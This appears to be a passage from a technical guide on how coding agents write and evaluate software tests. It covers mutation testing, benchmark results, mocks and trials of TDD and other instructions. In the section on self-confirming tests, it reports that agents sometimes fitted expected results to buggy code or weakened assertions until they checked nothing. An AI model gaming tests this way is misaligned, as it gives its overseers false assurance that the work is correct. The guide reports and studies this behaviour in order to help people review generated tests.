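A true relation can still be a poor test. Adding one cent per person to the bill should raise each share by one cent, if both lists of shares are sorted by size. The surplus-cents version satisfies this relation, and so does the version that drops the leftover cents. It's worth trying a proposed relation on a few deliberately wrong versions before relying on it. A relation can also be false. For example, doubling the bill doesn't always double every share, because three people splitting one cent pay 1, 0 and 0, but splitting two cents they should pay 1, 1 and 0.

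### Sorting bugs from false alarms

The studies differ widely in how many reports turned out to be real.

| Reports that people checked | Number | Real bugs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Becker and colleagues: questions sent to engineers | 41 | 8 (20%) |
| Maaz and colleagues: random sample, without the lowest-scoring fifth | 50 | 28 (56%) |
| Maaz and colleagues: reports with the top score | 21 | 18 (86%) |
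| Wang and colleagues: patches that behaved differently | 77 | 22 (29%) |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. People at Meta filtered the candidates before contacting any engineers, and the system looked only at changes that another model had flagged as risky. The 56% is probably higher than the rate across all 984 reports, because the sample left out the reports that a language model had scored lowest. Only 32% of the sample were both valid and worth reporting to the packages' maintainers. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which reports were valid.

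An agent can do the first checks itself by rerunning the test, confirming that the requirement allows the input, and finding the sentence that supports the expected result. At Meta, language models also scored each candidate, and discarding the lowest-scoring ones cut human reviewers' work by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe that this lost no real bugs, but they don't report an independent check.

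Their reviewers also collected patterns that usually indicate a false alarm, such as a faulty simulated component, a test that requires a certain number of calls to a function, or a test that requires data in a fixed order. A result that changes from true to false is more suspicious if nobody edited the expression that produces it. A change in behaviour is also more suspicious if it follows a refactoring that should have preserved behaviour.

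Someone who knows what the program should do has to make the final decision. Meta first shows that person a description of the change in behaviour, rather than a test, and asks whether the change was intended. For the bill splitter, the message could be: "For 100 cents and six people, one person now pays 20 cents and the others pay 16. Is that intended?" Engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so a rate of one real bug in five alarms was acceptable. Four of the eight real bugs would have caused serious failures.

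Checking a report takes much longer for people who don't maintain the code. In the later phase of the Python study, Maaz and colleagues had three outside experts review the most serious reports, which took an average of an hour each. The maintainers can still disagree with the experts. One early report was about a function in the date library dateutil that placed Easter on a Friday in some years. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was using a different calendar.

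The test printed in that Easter report could never have failed, because it ignored all exceptions, and in Python a failed assertion is an exception. In another run, the agent noticed that it had made the same mistake. After it removed the code that ignored exceptions, the test failed and exposed a real bug. Adversarial tests that pass therefore need checking as well.

Some failures are neither bugs nor false alarms. An adversarial test of `split_bill(100, 0)` fails with a division error, but the requirement doesn't cover groups of zero people. Returning an empty list would break the rule about the sum, since the total would be 0 instead of 100. A clearer error message may be the best answer, but the agent should report the gap in the requirement and leave the code alone. This gap is also why the property-based test above starts at one person.

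### When to stop and which tests to keep

An agent asked to find a bug may stop at the first one. Jing and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8, when asked only for a failing test, exposed at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. When told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification, it found 81% of the bugs, up from 39%. Both instructions changed at once, so the study can't show how much each contributed, but asking the agent to cover every rule takes little effort.

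One bug can also hide others, as Axon's parser showed, so the tests have to run again after every fix. Rinard's rule for testing Axon's optimisations, which change a program to make it faster, was to stop only after eight half-hour rounds in a row had found nothing new. Rounds five to seven were clean, but round eight found another fault, which would have been missed if testing had stopped after three clean rounds.

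Few ordinary changes justify hours of testing. A test with 300 independent random inputs has a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one generated input in 100. This calculation doesn't cover inputs that the generator never produces, so improving the generator is often more useful than running more inputs. For a small change, a few thousand generated inputs and one pass through the list of risky areas are usually enough, but code that handles payments or converts stored data warrants more testing.

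Whenever an adversarial test finds a real bug, the smallest failing case should go into the suite as a regression test:

```python
def test_two_cents_three_people():
    check_shares(split_bill(2, 3), 2, 3)
```

The property-based test is worth keeping too if it runs quickly. In the suite that every change must pass, it should use a fixed random seed so that an old bug doesn't block an unrelated change. A separate nightly run can try new inputs. Tests of undefined behaviour should stay out of the suite until someone has decided what the behaviour should be.

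Most adversarial tests pass, and some of those are still useful. Over one month, 7,987 of the 8,797 tests in Meta's system passed on the change they were meant to break, and Becker and colleagues suggest keeping such tests to guard against future regressions. A passing test belongs in the suite only if its expected result comes from the requirement and it checks something the other tests don't.

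## Checking whether the tests can be trusted

A test suite can accept wrong code because its tests are too weak to detect the fault, or reject correct code because a test is too strict.

The exact test from the bug fix, which requires `[34, 33, 33]`, makes both mistakes. Such mistakes are hard to see by reading the test. It is easier to run the test on several versions of the code, some right and some wrong, and see which ones pass.

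### What line coverage leaves out

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Measuring it helps find lines that no test runs and therefore no test checks. But a test can run a line without checking what it does. The two oldest tests for `split_bill`, which split 100 cents among four people and 90 cents among three, run every line of the repaired function, so its coverage is 100%. They would also pass on the original version, which lost the leftover cents. Deleting the assertions from both tests would leave coverage at 100%.

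Coverage can't reveal an over-strict test either, because a test runs the same lines whether its expected result is right or wrong.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the tests on each. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) defines a mutant as killed if a test passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and the mutation score as the share of mutants killed. Common tools are mutmut for Python and StrykerJS for TypeScript.

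The last line of the repaired `split_bill` is a good place to plant faults:

```python
    return [base + 1] * extra + [base] * (people - extra)
```

Suppose the suite contains only the two oldest tests and the test that the shares for 100 cents and three people sum to 100.

| Planted fault | 100 cents, 4 people | 90 cents, 3 people | Sum for 100 cents, 3 people | Killed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `base + 1` becomes `base` | Passes | Passes | 99, fails | Yes |
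| `people - extra` becomes `people` | Passes | Passes | 133, fails | Yes |
| `base + 1` becomes `base + extra` | Passes | Passes | 100, passes | No |

The mutation score is 2 of 3. The two oldest tests kill nothing, despite their full coverage. The `base + extra` mutant survives because 100 cents among three people leaves one cent over, and adding `extra` is then the same as adding 1. With six people, four cents are left over. The mutant charges four people 20 cents and two people 16, which makes 112, so this test kills it:

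```python
def test_sum_six_people():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 6)) == 100
```

Surviving mutants show where a test is missing. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system in which agents update tests, separates mutants on lines that no test runs from mutants that survive on lines that a test does run. It treats the second group as a sign of weak assertions. Weak assertions are often the cause, but here the assertion on the sum was strong enough and only the input had to change.

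Agents can work through a list of surviving mutants quickly. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on large software systems, found that the original tests killed 1,031 of 1,688 mutants. It then used Codex and Claude Code to write tests for the surviving mutants and for poorly covered code, which raised the total killed to 1,620, or 96%. It rejected any new test that depended on the program's internal names, because such a test could be too strict.

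### What a mutation score can't settle

With the new test, the suite catches all three planted faults and the score is perfect. Yet it still accepts the version of `split_bill` that charges all surplus cents to the first person, because the shares always sum to the total. No small edit of the last line produces that version, so the tool would never have generated it. Mutation testing relies on the assumption that tests which catch small faults also catch complicated ones, which *AgentAssay* calls the coupling effect. Earlier research cited in *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this assumption. It found that suites that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, but that some real faults have no counterpart among the usual mutants.

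Some mutants can't be killed at all. Suppose the function had a shortcut for bills that divide evenly:

```python
    if extra == 0:
        return [base] * people
```

If the tool changes the condition to `extra < 0`, the shortcut never runs, but the last line returns the same shares. This is an equivalent mutant, a changed program that behaves exactly like the original. Equivalent mutants should not count towards the score, but somebody has to recognise them first, and no general method can do that for every program. A target of 100% can therefore lead people to waste time on mutants that no test can catch.

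It also encourages over-strict tests. A mutant that puts the larger shares at the end of the list returns `[33, 33, 34]`, which the requirement allows. Only a test that requires a specific order can kill it. An agent told to kill every mutant might write that test, which would raise the score but make the suite worse. Before adding a test for a surviving mutant, someone should check that the mutant breaks the requirement.

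Mutation testing is also slow, because the tool runs tests for every mutant. If the suite takes 30 seconds, 120 mutants take an hour. Teams can save time by mutating only the changed lines, running only the tests that reach those lines, or testing only a sample of the mutants. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) used at most 120 mutants per project. With a random sample of that size, a score near 50% is accurate to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to tell a poor suite from a good one but not to compare two similar ones.

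### How many planted faults agents' tests catch

Pasternak and colleagues removed the tests from 240 projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones: Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. On average, all three agents' tests killed more mutants than the human-written ones. The lead shrank in larger projects, and in those with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex did about as well as the original developers.

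Much of Claude Code's advantage came from writing more tests. It wrote over seven times as many as the developers had, and each covered 2.2 lines of the program on average, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test and 11.6 for one of Codex's. It also used 6.4 times as much output text as Codex per mutant killed. A reviewer has to read all those tests, so a slightly lower score from a much smaller suite may be preferable.

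The agents did worse at translating tests. When they translated test suites from C++ to Rust, the new suite killed fewer mutants than the original in 55% of projects. A team that ports a program with its tests should run mutation testing again on the translated suite.

The agents in that study could read and run a working program, but *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents only a written specification for each of 165 applications. Each mutant broke one requirement. Claude Opus 5's tests detected 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra's detected 50.1%, although about 95% of each model's tests passed on the correct program. When the same two models wrote programs from these specifications, the programs passed about 92% of the reference tests.

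One specification required a `run` command to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored every path after the first. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two paths and killed the mutant, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried only one path and missed it. Agents didn't score higher when they were also given the working program, so a lack of information probably didn't cause the low scores. The scores are low partly because the faults are so narrow. A typical application has 679 reference tests, and 73% of the mutants fail only one. Bugs in everyday work often fail more than one test.

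*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had patched for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The existing tests in the files the agents edited caught 45.6% of the faults, the agents' own tests 68.1%, and the benchmark's hidden tests 77.1%. The agents' tests and the hidden tests did worse on edits that the task didn't need, each catching only 31.2% of the faults there.

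### Testing the tests on right and wrong patches

None of these scores measures how often a suite rejects correct code written in a different way. Measuring that requires running the suite on correct solutions as well as faulty ones. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had already required generated tests to pass on the developers' fix and fail on several plausible wrong patches. Lu and colleagues added a large collection of correct patches that differ from the developers' own.

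Their benchmark, released in October 2026, has 619 tasks in ten programming languages. For each task, they collected patches from many models and ran the official tests on them. Patches that passed went into the correct group and the rest into the wrong group. After removing near-duplicates and keeping at most 128 varied patches per group, they had 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches, 82,579 in all. An agent reads the issue and the old code and writes a test suite, which the benchmark then runs on every version. Four measures describe the result:

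```text
reproduced     = the suite fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix
rejected       = wrong patches the suite rejects / all wrong patches for the task
accepted       = correct patches the suite accepts / all correct patches for the task
fully reliable = reproduced, and rejected = 100%, and accepted = 100%
```

The table gives averages over all tasks for three of the 12 agent-model combinations. The range in the last row is the 95% confidence interval for the share of fully reliable tasks.

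| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Issue reproduced | 59.29% | 65.11% | 68.17% |
| Wrong patches rejected | 88.57% | 83.74% | 85.91% |
| Correct patches accepted | 50.20% | 62.19% | 66.76% |
| Tasks with every wrong patch rejected | 47.66% | 34.89% | 32.47% |
| Tasks with every correct patch accepted | 28.59% | 30.37% | 31.34% |
| Fully reliable tasks | 9.21% | 7.92% | 7.11% |
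| Range | 6.95–11.47% | 5.82–10.02% | 5.17–9.21% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of fully reliable tasks of any combination, but its lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 was the best at reproducing the issue, which is the only requirement for a test in SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench Verified. But reproducing the issue is weak evidence of how a test will perform on other solutions.

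Rejecting correct patches matters most when an agent uses its own tests to judge its work. Suppose agents produce 100 patches for such tasks and 80 are correct. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, about 40 of the correct patches and 2 of the wrong ones would pass the tests. About 95% of the passing patches would be correct, but so would 40 of the 58 that don't pass. An agent that always edits the code after a failure would often change correct code. The calculation is rough because it applies one average to every task, and because the benchmark counts a run without a clear result against the suite. It still gives a good reason to check the test as well as the code when a generated test fails.

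### The Caddy case

Both mistakes appear in a test that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for the web server Caddy. The setting `default_bind` lists the network addresses the server should listen on. When a user gave several addresses, Caddy failed to read the second one and didn't start. The test failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix, so it succeeded by the usual standard.

The test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error when `default_bind` was empty, so it rejected a patch that passes the official tests. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting. Across all the patches collected for this task, the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

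Requiring an error is plainly too strict. The other disagreement is harder to judge. If the order of the addresses doesn't matter to users, the official test is too strict because it checks the order, and the generated test correctly leaves it unchecked.

### How much weight the 9% can bear

The Caddy case shows one limit of the benchmark, which labels a patch "correct" or "wrong" by whether it passed the official tests. Lu and colleagues had a language model audit those tests, checked the results by hand, and removed 295 of the original 1,144 tasks, but some doubtful labels remain.

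They then removed another 230 tasks because many agents could reproduce the issue reliably, so the results cover difficult tasks, and agents would do better on an ordinary mix. Results differed widely between the three benchmarks that supplied the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites were fully reliable on 16.17% of the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks but on only 2.73% of those from DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks.

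Full reliability is also a very demanding standard, because a suite must judge every patch for a task correctly, and there are 133 per task on average. If a suite judged each patch correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 133 right on only 26% of tasks. This figure is only an illustration, since real errors tend to come in groups, as when one over-strict assertion rejects dozens of patches. Merging a single patch doesn't require 133 correct verdicts, so the average rates for rejecting wrong patches and accepting correct ones are more informative for everyday work. Suites do worse at accepting correct patches than at rejecting wrong ones.

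Training can improve these rates. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of test writing, selected by how well the tests separated correct from wrong patches. Its share of fully reliable tasks rose from 1.29% to 3.88%, and it resolved 71.8% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67.5%.

### What agents add in real projects

Agents often don't write tests in ordinary projects, though benchmarks instruct them to. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents and found test changes in 49.6% of those that changed the program's code. For merged pull requests in projects they could build, they ran the tests with and without the agent's additions and measured how many of the new lines the tests executed.

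| Pull requests with both code and test changes | Java | Python |
|---|---:|---:|
| New lines run by the existing tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| New lines run once the agent's tests are included | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's tests raised the figure | 23 of 64 | 136 of 605 |

A pull request with no coverage gain isn't always a bad sign, because the existing tests may already run every new line. This was true of 42% of such cases in Java but only 8% in Python. In about three-quarters of the Python cases, the agent had added new tests that ran none of the lines still uncovered. Error-handling code had the worst coverage. Tests missed 81% of the new lines that catch errors in Python and 86% in Java, though the Java figure is based on just 43 lines. If an agent adds an error message to `split_bill` for a group of zero people, that line is the first one to check.

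These figures don't show whether people do any better. Milanese and colleagues compared merged Java pull requests with and without an agent, and their results are more favourable to agents. Across all projects, the two groups changed tests almost equally often, in 60.1% of pull requests with an agent and 59.4% without. But agents are more common in projects that change tests less. For changes of the same size in a typical project, 55.0% of pull requests with an agent changed tests, compared with 45.8% without.

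The new tests were also similar in structure. The one consistent difference was that the test methods agents helped to add were more likely to check the result. Of these, 6.4% contained no such check, compared with 10.6% of those in other pull requests. A test without one fails only if the code crashes. Part of the difference may be due to the counting method, which missed checks inside helper functions, and people use these functions slightly more often.

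Milanese and colleagues could run the tests in 95 of the 391 projects. In those projects, they found no clear difference between agents' tests and human tests in how well they covered changes to the program. In pull requests that changed only tests, however, the agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they used, compared with 55.6% for the human tests. Only 11 projects had test-only pull requests from both agents and humans, so this gap needs confirmation. The study looked only at merged pull requests, which reviewers may already have corrected, and some pull requests counted as human may have involved agents that left no trace. It measured the tests' coverage and structure but not how many faults they would catch.

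### Mocks

Many programs depend on things that are awkward to use in a test, such as a payment service that charges real cards. A mock is a stand-in that returns prepared answers. It makes the test fast and repeatable, but the test then shows nothing about the part that the mock has replaced. The following test checks a receipt page that uses `split_bill`:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
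import receipts

def test_receipt():
    with patch("receipts.split_bill", return_value=[34, 33, 33]):
        assert receipts.render(100, 3) == "0.34 0.33 0.33"
```

The test checks how the page formats the amounts, and it would pass even if `split_bill` lost every leftover cent. If someone changed `split_bill` to return dollars instead of cents, the mock would still return cents, so the test would pass while the real page showed the wrong amounts. The test should use the real `split_bill`, since it is fast and has no side effects, though a mock makes sense for the payment service.

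Some mock-based tests, like the agent's tests for Vaccari's shop, check only that the program called a certain function, so they can be too strict. Lu and colleagues describe a bug in the database Redis, where a script passed a number in scientific notation to a command that accepts only ordinary whole numbers. One correct patch changed the scripting code, and another changed the library that converts numbers to text. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value accepts both patches, but one that requires a call to a particular helper function would accept only the patch that uses it.

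Agents may use mocks more than people do, though the evidence is mixed. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Part of that gap reflects which projects use agents. Within projects where agents were very active, the difference was small, with median shares of 36% for agent commits and 28% for the others. In projects with less agent activity, the difference was negligible. In Java, Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference between agents and people in how often new tests create mocks.

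Hora and Robbes counted commits that introduced names such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and didn't judge whether each mock was necessary, so their figures can't show that agents use too many mocks. Hora and Robbes recommend putting the project's rules for mocks in the instruction file the agent reads at the start of a session. A simple rule would be to mock only outside services, the clock and random values.

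### Tests that compare the code with itself

A self-confirming test takes its expected result from the code it is supposed to check. In the plainest form, it calls the same function twice:

```python
def test_split():
    expected = split_bill(100, 6)
    assert split_bill(100, 6) == expected
```

This test passes for any version of `split_bill` that gives the same answer each time, including one that returns nothing. A copied formula is harder to spot:

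```python
def test_split_formula():
    base, extra = divmod(100, 6)
    expected = [base + 1] * extra + [base] * (6 - extra)
    assert split_bill(100, 6) == expected
```

The formula happens to be right, but the test would repeat any mistake in the function. Mutation testing doesn't expose this problem, because the tool plants faults in the function but not in the test's copy of the formula. The two then disagree, so the test kills all three of the earlier mutants. Mutation testing uses the current code as the reference, so a test can assert a bug and still score well.

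Pasternak and colleagues read the records of 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. In 75 of them, or 11.1%, the final suite contained an expected result that the agent had fitted to the code or weakened. Sometimes the agent had identified the program's behaviour as wrong but wrote a test that preserved it. In other runs it took whatever the program printed for malformed input as the expected result, or loosened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property. The records show what the agent had identified at the time, but the finished test file usually doesn't, so a reviewer needs some way to examine the test itself.

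### Inspecting a generated test

The following checks cover both kinds of mistake for a test that matters. The agent can run the last three on a temporary copy of the code and show the output.

1. Find the sentence in the requirement that supports the expected result. If there isn't one, ask the person responsible for the requirement.
2. Find the assertion. If the agent edited an existing test, compare it with the old version to make sure that the assertion is still there and still as strict.
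3. See where the expected value comes from. It should be a value worked out by hand, a general rule or the output of an independent program.
4. List what the mocks replace, and make sure that the code under test isn't among it.
5. Replace the body of the function with `return None` and run the test. Pasternak and colleagues used this check to find tests that verify nothing. The test should fail.
6. Plant a fault that would do real damage, such as `base + extra`, and run the test again. It should fail, unless other tests cover that fault.
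7. Swap in a correct version that works differently, for example one that puts the larger shares last. The test should pass.

The table applies the last three checks to three tests of `split_bill(100, 6)`.

| Test | `return None` | `base + extra` | Correct, larger shares last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the function twice and compares | Passes, too weak | Passes, too weak | Passes |
| Requires `[17, 17, 17, 17, 16, 16]` | Fails | Fails | Fails, over-strict |
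| Uses `check_shares` | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Writing a different correct version takes the most effort of the three experiments, and people are likely to skip it, but it is the only one that can expose an over-strict test. A second model can write the alternative from the requirement alone. If the test rejects it, someone should check the requirement before changing the test or the code.

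## What happens when agents are told how to test

Inspecting generated tests one at a time is slow. Instructions such as "use TDD" or "use fuzzing" would save time if they led the agent to write better tests from the start, but experienced developers disagree about whether they do. Three trials published in 2026 found little or no benefit when the agent worked without supervision.

### Developers for and against

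In *Writing about Agentic Engineering Patterns*, Willison (2026) says he begins every session by telling the agent how to run the project's tests and then adds "use red/green TDD", where red means a failing test and green a passing one. He says this produces more succinct and reliable code for very little extra prompting. Agents sometimes write code that doesn't work or that nobody needs, and Willison argues that writing the test first protects against both. He also finds that the phrase works as shorthand for the whole procedure with every good model, including the step of checking that the test fails. Developers used to object that tests took too long to write and maintain, but Willison points out that an agent can now do this in minutes.

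Other developers report similar experiences. *Fragments* (2026) describes a developer who used Claude Code over the Christmas holidays to build an application of nearly 13,000 lines. He says TDD, which he insisted on for most features, kept the project manageable. In *turns out i was wrong about tdd*, a former sceptic reports now having more than 1,000 tests even in simple hobby projects and says they make agents' pull requests easier to review.

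Adam Tornhill came to the opposite conclusion after 25 years of using TDD and several years of teaching it. In *Practices I Abandoned with Agents* (2026), he describes TDD as a way of designing software in steps small enough for a person to think through, with tests as a side effect. When he started using agents in September 2025, he had them work in the same small steps. It worked, but he gained little except faster typing, which had never held him up. An agent can plan a whole function at once, so he sees no reason to make it work in increments that suit human thinking.

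He had already cut back on TDD once, when he switched to Clojure, a programming language that lets developers run each piece of code as they write it. This gave him faster feedback than tests did. He kept using TDD for maintenance, so his objection then was to using it for exploration.

Another objection is that agents don't really do TDD. According to marclove.pages.dev's *tdd in an agentic world* (2026), they often ignore the instruction to use it, or write the whole test file and implementation together and run the tests at the end.

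All of these developers were watching their agents closely, so we can't tell from their accounts which effects came from the instruction and which from their attention. That would require running the same task many times with and without the instruction, with the agent unsupervised.

### Thirty sets of instructions for one task

Dan Luu did this on a large scale in September 2026. He recounts in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* that he spent the first decade of his career at the chip designer Centaur, where about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock and engineers wrote almost no tests by hand.

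In Luu's trial, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstd, a file compression format, in Rust. One group of agents got no advice about testing. The others got either a short addition to the prompt, such as "Use test-driven development", or one of four skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. Luu ran each of the 26 prompt conditions and four skills 80 times at medium reasoning effort and 80 times at very high effort, for a total of 4,800 runs. The main measure was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

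The agents without advice did better than those in 21 of the other 29 groups. The table shows where ten of the groups placed in Luu's correctness ranking and what the agents in each mostly did.

| Instruction | Place out of 30 | What agents mostly did |
|---|---:|---|
| Luu's own skill | 1 | Picked out risky areas but seldom checked them independently |
| Property-based testing | 2 | Checked simple rules on very random inputs |
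| "Make no mistakes" | 6 | The same as with no instruction |
| No added instruction | 9 | Wrote ordinary tests |
| Metamorphic testing | 11 | Checked sensible relations, but not where the bugs were |
| Fuzzing | 15 | Sent in random bytes, which the program rejected |
| Mutation testing | 17 | Wrote ordinary tests and changed a little code by hand |
| TDD | 24 | Wrote twice as many tests, often too easy |
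| QuickCheck, a property-based testing library | 25 | Wrote a few very simple checks |
| Differential testing | 28 | Wrote the same code twice |

Luu warns against reading much into the exact order, and two results in the table support him. The prompt "Make no mistakes", which was a joke, ranked three places above giving no instruction, though he could find no difference between the two sets of runs. Property-based testing ranked second under its general name but 25th when the prompt named QuickCheck. Chance accounts for much of this, because if half the runs in a group of 80 succeed, the true success rate could easily be 11 percentage points higher or lower.

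TDD also did badly in a second trial, in which agents implemented IMAP, a protocol for reading email, so its poor result in the table is a little more reliable. Luu predicted before the trial that TDD would do badly, but with only 55% confidence.

Both tasks came with a detailed public specification, and a single model did most of the work. Luu hasn't published the full details of his set-up. Agents building a web shop from a vague request might respond differently to the same instructions.

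### Using a technique without its benefits

Luu then examined what the agents had done, which is more informative than the ranking. In most groups, the agents wrote their usual tests and added a token use of the technique they had been told to use.

A Zstd decoder has to read parts of the compressed data backwards, and agents often left out the reversal. Their tests missed this bug because the test data was the same in both directions. A decoder that reads the bits 1001 in the wrong order still gets 1001, so the test passes. With 1011 it would get 1101, and the test would fail. The test of `split_bill` with 90 cents and three people has the same weakness.

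The agents told to use TDD made a similar mistake. Zstd can divide data into four streams, with a small table to locate them. The TDD agents wrote more tests of this feature than the agents without advice, but were more likely to fail the hidden test for it. They tended to make all four streams in their tests identical and very simple, so a program that confused one stream with another could still return the right data.

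The TDD instruction did change how agents worked. In 67 of 160 runs, the agent had a failing test before it wrote any substantial code, compared with none of the 160 runs without advice. But only a few agents went through the cycle in small steps. Yossi Kreinin, who commented on the results for Luu, suggested that hard cases are more difficult to foresee before the code exists, because the author doesn't yet know which parts will be tricky. That would also explain why adversarial tests, written afterwards, catch different bugs. Nobody has tested his explanation. Agents that tried Verus, a formal verification tool, wrote equally poor tests of the four streams, for no obvious reason.

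Fuzzing had the largest gap between what the technique can do and how agents used it. Most agents sent random bytes to the program, which rejected them. Only 10 of 160 runs generated structured inputs, and half of those runs found real bugs, some of them hard to spot. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that asking agents for structured inputs is much more useful than just asking them to fuzz.

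None of the agents told to use differential testing wrote two complete versions of the program. They compared something in 135 of 160 runs, but usually it was a small piece of code they had written twice in the same way, with the same bug in both copies.

Even proofs didn't help if they covered the wrong thing. One step in Zstd calculates a number from two bytes:

```text
correct: byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
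wrong:   byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00
```

The wrong version replaces the last addition with an OR, an operation that combines two numbers bit by bit without carrying. The two versions give the same result when `byte1` and `byte2` are both 0, but if `byte2` is 1 instead, the correct result is 32,768 and the wrong one is 32,512. Some agents used a program called a solver to prove facts about this calculation but still wrote the wrong version.

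When the prompt asked for Rust's built-in tests, agents at medium effort wrote twice as many tests as usual, but correctness did not improve. The agents still left out important behaviour or wrote the wrong expected result.

### Popular skills and a short one

Longer instructions don't necessarily work better. The official skill for Hegel, a property-based testing library, is more than 20,000 tokens long with its reference material. It raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort, and the results were slightly worse than when the prompt only named the library. Agents may also never read a skill. Only 108 of 160 agents opened one from the security firm Trail of Bits.

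Another skill, from a collection that 250,000 people have starred on GitHub, tells agents to use red/green TDD. Agents with access to it scored almost as well overall as agents without advice, so the skill would look harmless judged by that score alone. But the earlier an agent read the skill, the worse its code tended to be. The seven agents that never opened it all passed every hidden test, as did nine that opened it late. Agents chose when to open the file, so those that skipped it may have differed in other ways.

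Luu also wrote a short skill of his own in a couple of minutes. In summary, it told agents to do the following:

1. Before coding, consider where subtle bugs are likely. For each area, name the likely mistakes and misreadings, and find a check on which they would give different results. Prefer asymmetric inputs and values on both sides of a boundary.
2. After coding, work out the results for risky areas again in a fresh context, without looking at the code or reusing its helper functions.
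3. Where possible, use property-based tests or random inputs, and spend little effort on checking only that nothing crashes.
4. Steer random inputs towards interesting parts of the program, which may require structured inputs.
5. If a detail is uncertain, settle it by independent reasoning, again in a fresh context.

The group with this skill scored highest of all 30, but the skill didn't work as Luu had planned. Agents almost never started a fresh context. They were good at naming risky areas, including the reversed bits, but no better at testing that feature. In one run, the agent identified the reversal as a risk, worked out the result separately and audited its code, but still tested it with a palindrome. Luu considers the skill a first draft that isn't ready to use.

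The first item closely resembles the adversarial pass for `split_bill`. The trial is weak evidence for the method, since the lead might be due to chance and the agents followed only parts of the skill.

### TDD against no TDD in five batches

Birgitta Böckeler's experiment in *TDD inside the agent loop* (August 2026) was much smaller but looked more closely at TDD. She had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three programs, each starting from an empty project: a small one to check medical appointment codes, a medium one to turn lines of data into a report, and a larger one to run a loyalty points scheme. Every prompt required tests that covered at least 80% of the code.

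She produced five batches, each with two solutions built with TDD and two built without it. A separate agent read the records of the TDD sessions to confirm that they had roughly followed the procedure. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the solutions without being told how Sonnet had made them. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and the mutation scores are in the same order as the ranks.

| Batch | Ranks without TDD | Ranks with TDD | Mutation scores without TDD | Mutation scores with TDD |
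|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 89.6%, 92.3% | 93.6%, 93.2% |
| Medium, round 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 84.2%, 89.6% | 81.0%, 77.3% |
| Medium, round 2 | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | not given | not given |
| Medium, round 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 89.6%, 84.2% | 90.2%, 81.1% |
| Larger | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 86.9%, 89.4% | 85.6%, 85.2% |

In round 2 of the medium task, Böckeler added two solutions in which the agent wrote tests first but didn't work in small steps, bringing the total to six. Those two came second and fifth. For round 3, she put more emphasis on design and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) in the TDD prompt. One solution with the new prompt came first and the other last.

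According to Opus, the TDD solutions may have ranked lower because the first test tended to determine the code's structure, which the agent rarely reconsidered. Without TDD, the agent planned the data types, edge cases and overall structure before writing any code. The agent using TDD also didn't implement behaviour it hadn't thought to test. In round 2, for example, both TDD solutions crashed on malformed input.

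The ranking is weak evidence, however, because Böckeler used a model to judge the solutions and didn't define good quality for it. She also reused the same two non-TDD solutions to the medium task in all three rounds, so the five batches contain only six different solutions without TDD. If those two happened to be unusually good, they would have ranked well three times.

The reuse does let us check the judge's consistency, since Opus ranked the same code more than once. In round 1, it found no correctness bugs in the solution with 75 tests and ranked it above the one with 107. In rounds 2 and 3, it reversed that order, and in round 3 it found that the solution with 75 tests crashed on certain special values. Since the ranking of identical code can change between rounds, a difference of one or two ranks doesn't mean much.

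The mutation scores, which don't depend on anyone's taste, show no clear advantage for either approach. They also can't replace judging the code itself. The worst-ranked solution to the larger task had the highest mutation score in its batch, but it used loyalty points in the wrong order and let customers spend points dated in the future.

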